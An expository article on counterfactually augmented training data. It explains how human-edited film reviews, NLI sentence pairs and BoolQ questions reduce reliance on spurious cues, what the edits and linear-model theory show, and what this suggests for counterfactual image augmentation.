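# What human-edited text counterfactuals teach about counterfactual image augmentation

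## Irrelevant cues, shifting data and counterfactual pairs

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is classifier training data that combines original examples (the seed examples) with edited versions of them. Each edit changes as little as possible while making a different label correct. For example, a person changes the few words that make a film review negative and labels the result positive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method for text in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, to make classifiers depend less on cues that are irrelevant to the label. Image classifiers also depend on such cues, and researchers have since tried to correct this by training on edited photographs.

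### How a classifier comes to use the wrong cue

Training a classifier on labelled examples means repeatedly comparing its outputs with the labels and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine those outputs, to reduce the errors. Training uses no information about why a label is correct, so the classifier tends to rely on any property of the input that helps predict the labels in the training set.

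A linear bag-of-words model ignores word order, gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than some threshold. When Kaushik and his co-authors trained such models on about 1,700 film reviews from IMDb, "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review, along with "script", "minutes" and "jesus", while "romantic" was a sign of a positive one. But "horror" names a genre, and presumably the horror films in that sample had drawn more bad reviews than good ones. The word therefore lowers a review's score even when the reviewer is calling something the best horror film in years.

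In images, a classifier can do well on seagulls by detecting beaches, because people mostly photograph seagulls there and sand and surf fill more of the picture than the bird does. This shortcut fails when the object appears somewhere else. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial recognition service a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

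Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying this problem. Its makers pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the training images by combination: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of them. A standard image network trained on this set reached 93.6% accuracy on the test images overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched images from training, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

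A better training method generally can't find the intended rule, because the training data don't distinguish it from other rules that fit. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied freely.

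*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why models tend to rely on the easy cue. It studies a two-layer network and a true label that depends on whether two yes/no inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. The training data also contain an irrelevant feature that predicts the label by itself. The paper proves that this simpler feature competes with the real signal during training and eventually suppresses it. Networks in practical use are very different from a two-layer network, so the result is better read as describing a mechanism than as predicting how a particular model will behave.

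### Robust features, spurious features and data from elsewhere

A *robust feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same when the data source changes. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. These definitions follow Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that "excellent" and "awful" are robust for judging opinions, because they mean much the same in a review of a film and a review of a toaster. The genre word "horror" is spurious if it predicts the label in film reviews, because it doesn't help with toaster reviews.

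The 2019 paper gives a different test for spuriousness, which an editor can apply without collecting a second dataset. The editor changes the feature and checks whether the label still fits. A seagull moved to a car park is still a seagull, so the beach is spurious. The two tests mostly agree, but some features are hard to classify under both. Geirhos et al. show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals and often a good guide to what they are. The mistake is treating it as the whole definition and ignoring shape.

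*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data are test data from a different source than the training data, or from different conditions. They can expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature, which the usual way of testing cannot. Researchers normally shuffle one collection of examples, train on part of it and test on the rest, so a cue that works in one part works equally well in the other. Beery and her co-authors trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement) in the American Southwest, then tested it on other photographs from the same ten places and on photographs from nine new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

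A further experiment suggests that background doesn't explain all of that. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping helped a great deal at both, but error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from one site to the next, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

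Size alone has not removed the problem from images. Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them on the task. On the worst combination of bird and background, CLIP scored 31.5%, SAM 3 38.0% and Qwen3-VL 70.6%, compared with 60.0%, 64.1% and 86.5% overall. Qwen3-VL had a prompt instructing it to ignore the background. These results may partly reflect difficulty with birds (60% is poor for a choice between two) or a bias towards one of the two answers, but reliance on backgrounds would produce gaps of this size.

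### The two text tasks

*Sentiment analysis* means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For example, "The plot drags and the jokes are stale" is negative. The CAD work on this task starts from IMDb film reviews.

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or might be true or false given the premise (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, by paying people to write hypotheses for photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). In the standard example, which comes from SNLI, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field". The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The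 pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

An NLI model should need both sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. People writing hundreds of hypotheses had fallen into habits. They negated a caption to contradict it, added a purpose to write something neutral, and replaced a specific word with a general one to write something that followed. The instructions probably reinforced these habits, since the dogs-in-a-field example contains "animals" and "outdoors", which are among the words that most strongly signal entailment in the finished corpus. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports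 that in its NLI data the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions.

### Counterfactual pairs and two kinds of edit

A *counterfactual pair* is a seed example and its edited version. One IMDb review describes "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and awards 3 stars out of 10. An editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left everything else the same. The word "sports" therefore occurs once with a negative label and once with a positive one. In an NLI example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". An editor changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise.

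In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) made two kinds of image pairs from the same photographs. With a picture of a cat in a room, they could erase the cat and fill the hole to blend with the room, which makes the label "cat" incorrect, or they could keep the cat and replace the room, which leaves the label as correct as before.

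Erasing the cat and replacing the room teach a classifier in opposite ways. Erasing the cat is close to a *label-flipping edit*, which changes whatever decides the label, and therefore the correct label, but leaves irrelevant material alone. Replacing the room is a *label-preserving edit*, which changes something irrelevant and leaves the correct label alone.

Erasing an object only partly matches what the text editors did. They turned a negative review into a positive one, which is the other class in the task. Erasing the cat from a picture of a room leaves an image that belongs to no class, so Chang and his co-authors had to label it "not cat" and train the classifier to lower its probability for "cat" on that picture. The stricter image equivalent would be the same room and sofa with a dog in place of the cat.

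The text datasets consist mainly of label-flipping edits, while much of the image work uses label-preserving ones, partly for a practical reason. In a photograph, the animal and its surroundings occupy different pixels, so software that has the animal's outline can change one and leave the other. In Roder and Schweighofer's method, one network marks which patches are foreground, another fills in the background behind the removed animal, and the program then pastes each animal onto backgrounds from elsewhere in the training set. In a review, the same sentences convey both genre and judgement. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had no tool that could separate the two, so they hired people. Label-preserving edits of text do exist. Their paper describes some earlier programs that changed "he" to "she" in sentences like "the doctor ran because he is late", to weaken the link between gender and occupation.

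### Augmentation, fine-tuning and the same-size control

*Augmentation* means adding altered copies of examples to a training set. Most image augmentation is simpler than swapping backgrounds. Beery and her co-authors, for instance, cropped their photographs at random, flipped them left to right and distorted the colours. These edits preserve the label and can be made without knowing what is in the picture.

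*Fine-tuning* means taking a network already trained on a very large general dataset (the *pretrained* model) and continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a specific task. Nearly all the experiments relevant here use fine-tuning, starting from language models such as BERT and RoBERTa for text and from networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection for images. The starting point makes a large difference. When trained on the same 1,700 original reviews, one of the 2019 paper's linear models scored 80% on unedited test reviews and 51% on their edited versions, which is about chance, while fine-tuned BERT scored 87% and 82%. The paper suggests that BERT's earlier training had included text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. If so, edited data have less to correct in a pretrained model, and the same may be true for images.

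A *same-size control* is a comparison model trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set contains. Adding edited examples makes a dataset bigger, and bigger datasets usually give better classifiers whatever they contain. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used this control in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three NLI training sets: 1,700 seed examples, the 8,300 examples that result from adding edited versions of those seeds, and 8,300 ordinary examples from SNLI. They then tested on MNLI, a corpus with premises from ten other sources of text. Because the augmented set is about five times the size of the seed set, only a comparison with the ordinary 8,300 can separate the effect of editing from the effect of having more data. In that comparison, the augmented set did not yield better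 generalization.

The same doubt applies to images. Chang and his co-authors found that replacing backgrounds improved accuracy even on ordinary test photographs, where a classifier gains nothing by ignoring the background. This surprised them, and they attributed it to the edited copies giving the network more images of the objects to learn from, which would make the gain at least partly due to having more data.

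The text experiments can inform image research because they have already raised the question of what editing adds beyond extra data. But they mostly tested small, label-flipping changes made by paid editors, whereas image researchers mostly use software to make label-preserving changes. What do the text results predict for classifiers trained on edited images, and for which kind of edit?

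## How people edited reviews and sentence pairs

A seed example and its edited version differ only in what the editor changed, so any prediction for images based on the text experiments depends first on those changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton left the choice of what to change to workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 wrote edits that ended up in the finished datasets.

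### Seeds and instructions

Kaushik and colleagues (ICLR 2020) took their film reviews from the 25,000 in the training half of a standard IMDb dataset. They dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 of the remaining 20,000 at random, half positive and half negative. The longest of these had about 330 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

Two workers edited each review. They saw the text with a new label and had to make "a small number of changes" so that the label described the review accurately. The edited review had to stay coherent, and the workers could not make unnecessary changes.

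The third condition makes a counterfactual pair different from two unrelated reviews. Without it, a worker could have written a new review with the opposite verdict, and the mentions of horror and scripts would have changed along with the opinions. It is also the hardest condition to enforce, because someone checking an edited review can see that it is now positive but can't easily tell whether a smaller edit would have been enough. The only reported reasons for rejecting reviews were unchanged sentiment and spam.

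For NLI they drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with the three labels in equal numbers. The instructions called the labels "definitely True", "definitely False" and "May be True", which are plainer names. Workers edited each seed pair to fit each of the two labels it didn't already have. In one task they changed only the hypothesis, and in another only the premise, so each seed led to four edited pairs.

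Gururangan et al. showed that a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Editing the premises separately addresses this weakness. Once workers have edited a premise to fit each of the other two labels, the same hypothesis occurs three times in the data, once under each label, so its wording does not help a classifier tell those three pairs apart. Editing the hypothesis gives no such guarantee, because each new hypothesis occurs only once and is written by a paid worker doing much the same job as the people whose habits caused the problem in SNLI.

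### Checks and final sizes

Over four weeks the authors read every edited review and rejected about 2%. They approved neither version for 60 of the 2,500 seed reviews. If edits had failed independently of one another, this would have happened for only about one review, so some reviews were probably hard to reverse, although the paper gives no reasons. For each of the other 2,440 seeds, the authors picked one approved version at random. That gave 1,707 training reviews with their revisions, 245 for validation (tuning during training) and 488 for testing.

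For the sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues hired a different set of workers to check the labels, with three judging each pair. When all three agreed, the researchers followed their decision. Otherwise, the researchers looked at the pair themselves. A seed stayed in the dataset only if all four of its edits were valid, and about 9% of the data was discarded. Under this rule, a failure rate of about 2.4% per edit is enough to lose 9% of the seeds if the failures are independent, so the loss doesn't mean that sentence pairs were much harder to edit than reviews.

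This produced 6,664 revised training pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis, plus 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. The training pairs and their 1,666 seeds make up the 8,300 examples that Huang, Liu and Bowman later compared with ordinary SNLI data. Because each seed appears in five nearly identical versions, the language in the set is less varied than its size suggests. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in it, compared with 60,200 in ordinary SNLI data of the same size.

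A later check was less favourable to the labels. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) showed a sample of the human-edited pairs to three new annotators each, without the originals, and took the majority answer. About 83% of the pairs had the label the editor intended, and 88% had a different label from the seed's. The weakest direction was from contradiction to neutral, at 73%. One of the original paper's examples suggests why annotators might disagree with an editor. The editor changed "A woman is cutting something with scissors" to "A woman is reading something about scissors", and the new sentence is labelled a contradiction of "A woman uses a tool". But a woman reading about scissors might be using a tool, so "neutral" would also be defensible.

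*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used a trained classifier instead of people and got a higher figure. The classifier gave the intended label to about 94% of both the edited reviews and the edited sentence pairs, compared with 98% and 97% for the unedited text. However, the study excluded the neutral label, which is involved in much of the disagreement.

### What the editors changed

People changed a smaller share of the text in reviews than in single sentences. Treviso and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to its length. It averaged 0.14 for the reviews and 0.42 for the SNLI sentences. That is around 26 tokens in a review of average length (184 tokens) and about three words in a hypothesis of seven or eight words, where it seems hard to flip the label by changing much less.

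Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in the review edits. Some are straightforward, such as adding "predictable" before "landscape and setting" in a description of Atlantis, replacing "captivating" with "mind numbing", or changing the star rating, as in the review of the sports movie. Others keep the praise but undercut it. One editor changed a hidden world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". In another review, the editor put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "(who are they kidding?)".

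The sarcastic edit fits the method poorly. "Deep" and "realistic" normally help indicate that a review is positive, but after this edit they appear in a negative review as well as a positive one, just as a genre word would.

When editors made negative reviews positive, they mostly removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". When they made positive reviews negative, "bad" was the only plainly negative word among the ten most frequent insertions, and "movie" and "film" were the words they removed and inserted most often. Perhaps people criticize films in more varied ways than they praise them, or perhaps editors rewrote whole phrases more often when turning praise into criticism.

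The edits to sentence pairs change facts more than tone. One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the seed hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Removing the negation gave "The man wears glasses", which follows from the premise. Adding a detail gave "The man wears bifocals", which may or may not be true. Edits can also change quantities. If a premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children, "The lady has three children" is a contradiction and "The lady has many children" is an entailment.

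Editors often changed premises by adding or removing evidence. One deleted "in her left pocket" from a premise about a girl with a tennis ball, so the claim that the ball was in her pocket went from entailed to neutral. To make "A tall person on a bike" follow from a premise about a woman cycling in a competition, an editor added that the competition was "for people above 7 ft". The edited premise fits the label but is barely coherent.

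In general, people found the edits natural. Treviso and co-authors asked two readers to rate 50 edited reviews and two others to rate 50 edited sentence pairs. Both groups rated the human edits as more natural than those of two computer programs, and as a better fit for the new label. A classifier can still detect the editing in reviews. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sentence pairs, it did about as well as a rule that always answers "edited".

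### How far two editors agreed

Two people edited each review, so their choices can be compared. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap as the number of positions in the original review where both editors replaced or inserted something, divided by the number where at least one did. If each editor changes ten positions and four of them coincide, the score is 4 out of 16, or 25%. The average over all reviews was 25.5%. Similarity fell steadily with review length, from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for those of more than 300.

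An average of 25.5% is well above chance, since two editors who each marked 14% of the positions at random would score between 7% and 8%. So both editors tended to change some of the same words, but most of what one changed the other left alone, and both versions usually passed the check. Evidently there are many ways to reverse a review's verdict, especially if the review is long, and each editor picks a few. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found a similar pattern when it compared a program's edits to 76 IMDb reviews with edits that experts had written for the test set in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Both kinds of edit flipped the same classifier's output and were of similar size, but they generally changed different parts of the text.

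The score is crude because it depends only on where editors changed the text, not on what they wrote. If one editor replaces "captivating" with "dull" and another replaces it with "mind numbing", they count as agreeing completely. Two editors may also have the same idea but count as disagreeing, because one inserts "hardly" before a word and the other replaces the word.

The words an editor left unchanged may still help determine the label. The overlap between editors' changes was low, so a second editor would have changed different words. A counterfactual pair therefore doesn't separate the parts of a review that determine the label from the parts that don't. The disagreement between editors isn't visible in the finished dataset, which keeps only one edited version of each review. A classifier trained on it never sees the other editor's choices, although they were collected.

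### Clusters of edited questions in BoolQ

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, applied a similar procedure to questions and made several edited versions of each seed. Their seeds came from BoolQ, a set of 16,000 yes/no questions such as "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?" Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) had gathered these from anonymised Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The people who typed these questions wanted to know the answer, whereas paid workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses for the dataset.

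Workers first had to pass a test on the instructions. They then saw a question, its passage and the correct answer, and had to edit the question so that the answer flipped. They could add or remove at most four words, and the new question had to be in proper English. Four words is a generous limit, since the questions averaged about nine. In pilot runs, Khashabi and colleagues noticed that people edit "yes" questions differently from "no" questions, so they collected the two kinds in separate phases.

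To push workers past the easiest edits, they also asked them to keep producing versions until a RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on the original BoolQ questions, had low confidence in the correct answer. The model didn't have to get the question wrong, and not every question in the final set is hard for it.

Three other workers answered each edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers dropped questions without a consistent majority and those that most workers found unanswerable. In this first round, workers saw all the versions of a question together, which saved time but might have let them answer one version by comparing it with another, so in a second round workers answered each question on its own. Edits that didn't flip the answer could stay in the set with their true answer, so the clusters contain a mixture of flipped and unflipped questions.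 For example, workers edited "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?", whose answer is no, into "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" and "Will there be no season 4 of da vinci's demons?", whose answers are both yes. A third version only dropped the word "Will", which made the question ungrammatical and left the answer as no.

The finished set has 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, an average of 4.3 per cluster including the seed. The median is 3, so a minority of seeds account for a large share of the edits.

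Joshi and He sorted the training edits in both the SNLI and the BoolQ sets by simple rules. Their counts work out to these shares of the edits they sorted:

| Edit type | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a short phrase, leaving the rest of the sentence structure as it was | 40% | 35% |
| Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | 23% | 33% |
| Only inserts words | 21% | 10% |
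| Only deletes words | 8% | 1% |
| Changes a number or quantity | 5% | 8% |
| Adds or removes a negation | 3% | 13% |

Negation is about four times as common in BoolQ edits as in NLI edits, probably because negating a yes/no question flips its answer. In NLI, negation mainly moves a pair between entailment and contradiction. Negation also makes the edited BoolQ questions less like the real ones, which are search queries and, as Clark and colleagues noted, rarely contain it.

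How often editors use negation and antonyms depends partly on what text they are shown. In an experiment for *CORE* (2022), some workers editing sentence pairs also saw a few related sentences that a program had retrieved, and could borrow words from them. These workers relied less on negation and antonyms than those who saw only the pair.

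## Why changing one feature should reduce reliance on the others

The editors left most of each review unchanged, and the theory behind CAD concerns the unchanged words. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A classifier trained on them will treat the word as evidence of a negative review. If editors then reverse the sentiment of all 100 but keep "horror", the edited copies add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews. The word now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer helps predict the label.

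This works for any starting proportions and for every word that editors leave alone, including words that hardly anyone would think to remove. In the 2019 paper, linear models trained only on the original reviews, or only on the edited ones, gave high weights to words such as "will", "my", "has" and "something". When Kaushik and colleagues combined the two sets, these words stopped predicting sentiment.

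Collecting more data from the same source would not remove a correlation between a word and a label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes biased data collection as a person drawing examples from a balanced pool and throwing back, with probability *r*, any that combine a particular word with a particular label. The other label makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with that word. If *r* is one half, that share is two-thirds, however many examples the person collects. Adding a copy of each example, edited to change the label but keep the word, would bring the share back to one half.

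Kaushik and his co-authors checked this directly on the sentence pairs. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, on hypotheses without their premises, so that it could learn only the writers' habits. After training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, it got 60.2% of the SNLI test set right. After training on the 8,300 seeds and edits, it got 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Most of the remaining advantage over that baseline came from the seeds, since a network trained on the edited pairs alone scored 32.4%.

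For reviews, they deleted the edited words from the original training texts and trained on what was left, which should fit either verdict. An SVM (support vector machine, one of the paper's linear models) trained this way still classified 57.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly, against 50% for guessing. Fine-tuned BERT got 49.2%. The SVM's eight-point gain over guessing probably overstates the spurious signal. Two editors of the same review mostly changed different words, so deleting only one editor's choices must have left in some of the reviewer's opinion.

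### A linear model with four features

Joshi and He state the argument as a small mathematical model. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numerical features. The robust features $x_r$ and the spurious features $x_s$ both depend on the label in the same way:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped around zero). The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the features' average values when the label is +1, and they change sign when the label is −1. The feature $x_s$ is spurious only because $\mu_s$ may be different in the test data.

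The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Least-squares training chooses the weights $w$ that make this sum as close as possible to $y$, measured by the average squared difference. If every feature has noise of variance 1 and there is unlimited training data, the solution is

$$w = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ lists all the averages, robust and spurious together, and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. The formula treats both kinds of feature alike. A spurious feature that predicts the label as well as a robust one gets the same weight, since nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

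Suppose two robust features have averages of 0.6 and 0.8, and two spurious features have averages of 0.8 and 0.6. The squares of these averages add up to 2, so each feature's weight is its average divided by 3.

| | Robust 1 | Robust 2 | Spurious 1 | Spurious 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average when the label is +1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weight without edits | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Weight after complete edits | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

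Now an editor flips each example's label by changing its features. Joshi and He find that shifting the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$ makes the new label as probable as possible. In the four-feature example, this moves a positive example's robust features from around (0.6, 0.8) to around (−0.6, −0.8), where negative examples normally are. The spurious features stay around (0.8, 0.6), although the label is now −1.

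Least-squares weights depend on how each feature varies with the label and how the features vary with one another. In the combined set of originals and edits, each spurious value occurs once with each label, so on average the spurious features are uncorrelated with the label. Each spurious value also occurs once with the original robust values and once with the shifted ones, so the spurious features are uncorrelated with the robust features too. This second condition is necessary because a feature unrelated to the label can still get a weight if it helps correct for noise in another feature. Under both conditions, the spurious weights are zero and the robust weights are the same as they would be without the spurious features. The squared averages of the robust features add up to 1, so the divisor is 2 instead of 3.

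This result requires the editor to change every robust feature, because one that the editor leaves alone cancels out just as "horror" does.

In this example, complete edits lower accuracy on data like the training data from 92% to 84%, because the classifier no longer uses two useful cues. Its accuracy stays at 84% if the spurious features have no relation to the label in the test data, or if their relation to the label is reversed. The accuracy of the classifier without edits falls to 76% in the first case and 50% in the second. So in this model, edited data lower accuracy where the spurious features keep their relation to the label, and raise it where that relation has weakened enough.

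### Does the label cause the words, or the words the label?

Joshi and He's model generates the label first, then the features from it. In the follow-up to the 2019 paper, Kaushik and colleagues analysed both this direction and its opposite, since both are reasonable descriptions of a labelled review. In what they call the causal setting, an annotator reads a finished review and decides which label applies, so the words cause the label. In the anticausal setting, the reviewer has an opinion before writing, so the opinion causes the words. In both settings, a hidden common cause connects the spurious feature to the other variables. For instance, studios might spend less on horror films, which would link the genre to lower quality.

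A classifier uses a spurious feature for different reasons in the two settings. If the words cause the label, and the training data record the relevant words perfectly, a linear model gives the spurious feature no weight, because the robust feature already contains all the information it could add. The spurious feature gets weight only when the robust feature is measured with noise.

The size of this effect follows from their equations. Suppose all the effects have strength 1 and all the random terms have variance 1. Without measurement noise, the weights are 1 on the robust feature and 0 on the spurious one. With measurement noise of variance 1 on the robust feature, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and as that noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Measurement noise on the spurious feature shifts weight back to the robust one. If both features have measurement noise of variance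 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples represents the meaning of words imperfectly, and that this acts like measurement noise even though the text itself isn't blurred. The argument is plausible, and would explain why a model with better pretraining relies less on spurious cues, but they don't test it directly.

If the label causes the words, a classifier uses both the words and the genre even without measurement noise. The reviewer's opinion influences the wording but doesn't fully determine it, so the genre still adds some information about the opinion.

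In the causal setting, the editor sets the robust feature once to a value that fits the label and once to a value that doesn't. In the anticausal setting, the researcher changes the label, and the editor writes the review that the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion of the same film. Either way, the hidden common cause no longer connects the spurious feature to the label, so a linear model trained on the resulting data should ignore that feature even if it measures the robust one badly.

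The causal direction matters more for methods that try to get the same result without edited examples. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines the goal as a classifier whose predictions don't change when irrelevant parts of the input do. It shows that the right way to train such a classifier, and what it guarantees on new data, depend on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Photographs seem to fit the first case, called anticausal, fairly well, because a bird's species determines what it looks like.

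### Replacing words with random ones

Kaushik and colleagues based an experiment on the measurement-noise argument. If the words that editors changed are like the robust feature, then corrupting them in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious words, and its accuracy should fall most on reviews from other sources. Corrupting the unedited words should instead lower accuracy on IMDb and raise it elsewhere.

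They trained classifiers on the original IMDb reviews after replacing some of the edited words with random words from the vocabulary, in steps from 10% to 100%. Then they did the same with the unedited words. The results are averages over five runs. For an SVM, replacing all the words of either kind gave these accuracies:

| Test data | No words replaced | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
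|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 51.8% | 17.1% | 74.3% |
| Amazon product reviews | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| Twitter posts | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |

On IMDb itself, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10. On Yelp, replacing the edited words lowered the SVM's accuracy by 28.4 points by these figures (the paper's text gives 28.7). Replacing the unedited words in the training text raised its Yelp accuracy by 1.5 points, even though those words make up roughly six-sevenths of a typical review.

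The SVM's 17.1% accuracy on edited reviews is far below chance, which the theory explains well. Trained without the opinion words, the SVM relied on the other words, and these still point to "negative" in a negative review that someone has rewritten as positive.

The results for BERT match the theory only partly. As before, replacing the edited words reduced accuracy the most, by 31.4 points on Yelp and 18.4 on IMDb. But replacing all the unedited words also reduced accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, where the theory predicts a gain. With only 10% to 30% of them replaced, Yelp accuracy rose from 83.7% to about 85%, then fell as more were replaced. One likely reason is that BERT uses word order and learned from fluent text, so a review made almost entirely of random words is bad training material whatever the remaining words are.

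Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test on an older set of film reviews in which people had highlighted the words that justified the label but had not edited the text. An SVM lost 16.9 points on Yelp when random words replaced the highlighted text and 14.6 points when random words replaced the rest. Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, lost 26.4 points when the highlighted text was replaced. Kaushik and colleagues report that it gained 3.9 points when the rest was replaced, but their table shows a 3.9-point drop, from 88.6% to 84.7%.

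They also let software choose the important words. One method picked the words with the highest attention weights in a trained network, and another used the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the output. The contrast mostly disappeared. With the attention method, replacing the chosen words with random ones lowered the SVM's Yelp accuracy to 75.9%, and replacing the other words lowered it to 74.4%. The people's choices therefore contained information that these two methods missed.

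For NLI, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on SNLI pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the label. They used only pairs with at least ten marked words, which left no neutral pairs, so the task was to tell entailment from contradiction. Replacing all the marked words lowered scores by about 20 points on SNLI and by 21 to 32 points on four other test sets, two made of edited pairs and two from MNLI. Replacing the unmarked words lowered scores by 6.2 points on SNLI and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other four sets.

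The marked words clearly mattered more, but replacing the unmarked words didn't raise accuracy on any of the four sets. The comparison was also uneven, because most of the words are marked in pairs with ten or more marked words, so replacing them destroys more of the text. When the researchers used pairs with similar numbers of marked and unmarked words, the gap narrowed. On MNLI, accuracy then fell by 20 to 22 points when they replaced the marked words and by 12 to 15 when they replaced the unmarked ones.

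Almost any theory would predict that a sentiment classifier does worse when its training data lose the words that express opinions. The more distinctive prediction is that accuracy on outside sources should rise when the data lose the other words instead. That happened on all three outside sources for the SVM and on two of the three for a recurrent network, but not for fully noised BERT or for NLI. The experiment also tests the analogy between edited words and robust features, but it doesn't settle how much a classifier gains from training on the edited reviews.

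The authors call their analysis speculative and acknowledge a gap between messy text and the neat variables of a linear model. They offer the model as a useful abstraction, not a full account of why CAD works. They also point out that spurious cues sometimes carry over. A link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may also hold for audiobooks, in which case a classifier gains nothing by ignoring genre. In the four-feature example, complete edits lower accuracy from 92% to 84% when the spurious cues carry over.

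### Where real text and images depart from the model

The linear model has separate robust and spurious features, so an editor can change one without changing the other. Features of language often can't be separated this way. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as the punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. A classifier should ignore the punctuation but can't ignore "not", even though "not" on its own doesn't reliably indicate whether a review is positive. Training that drives the weight of "not" to zero would remove a cue that even an ideal reader needs.

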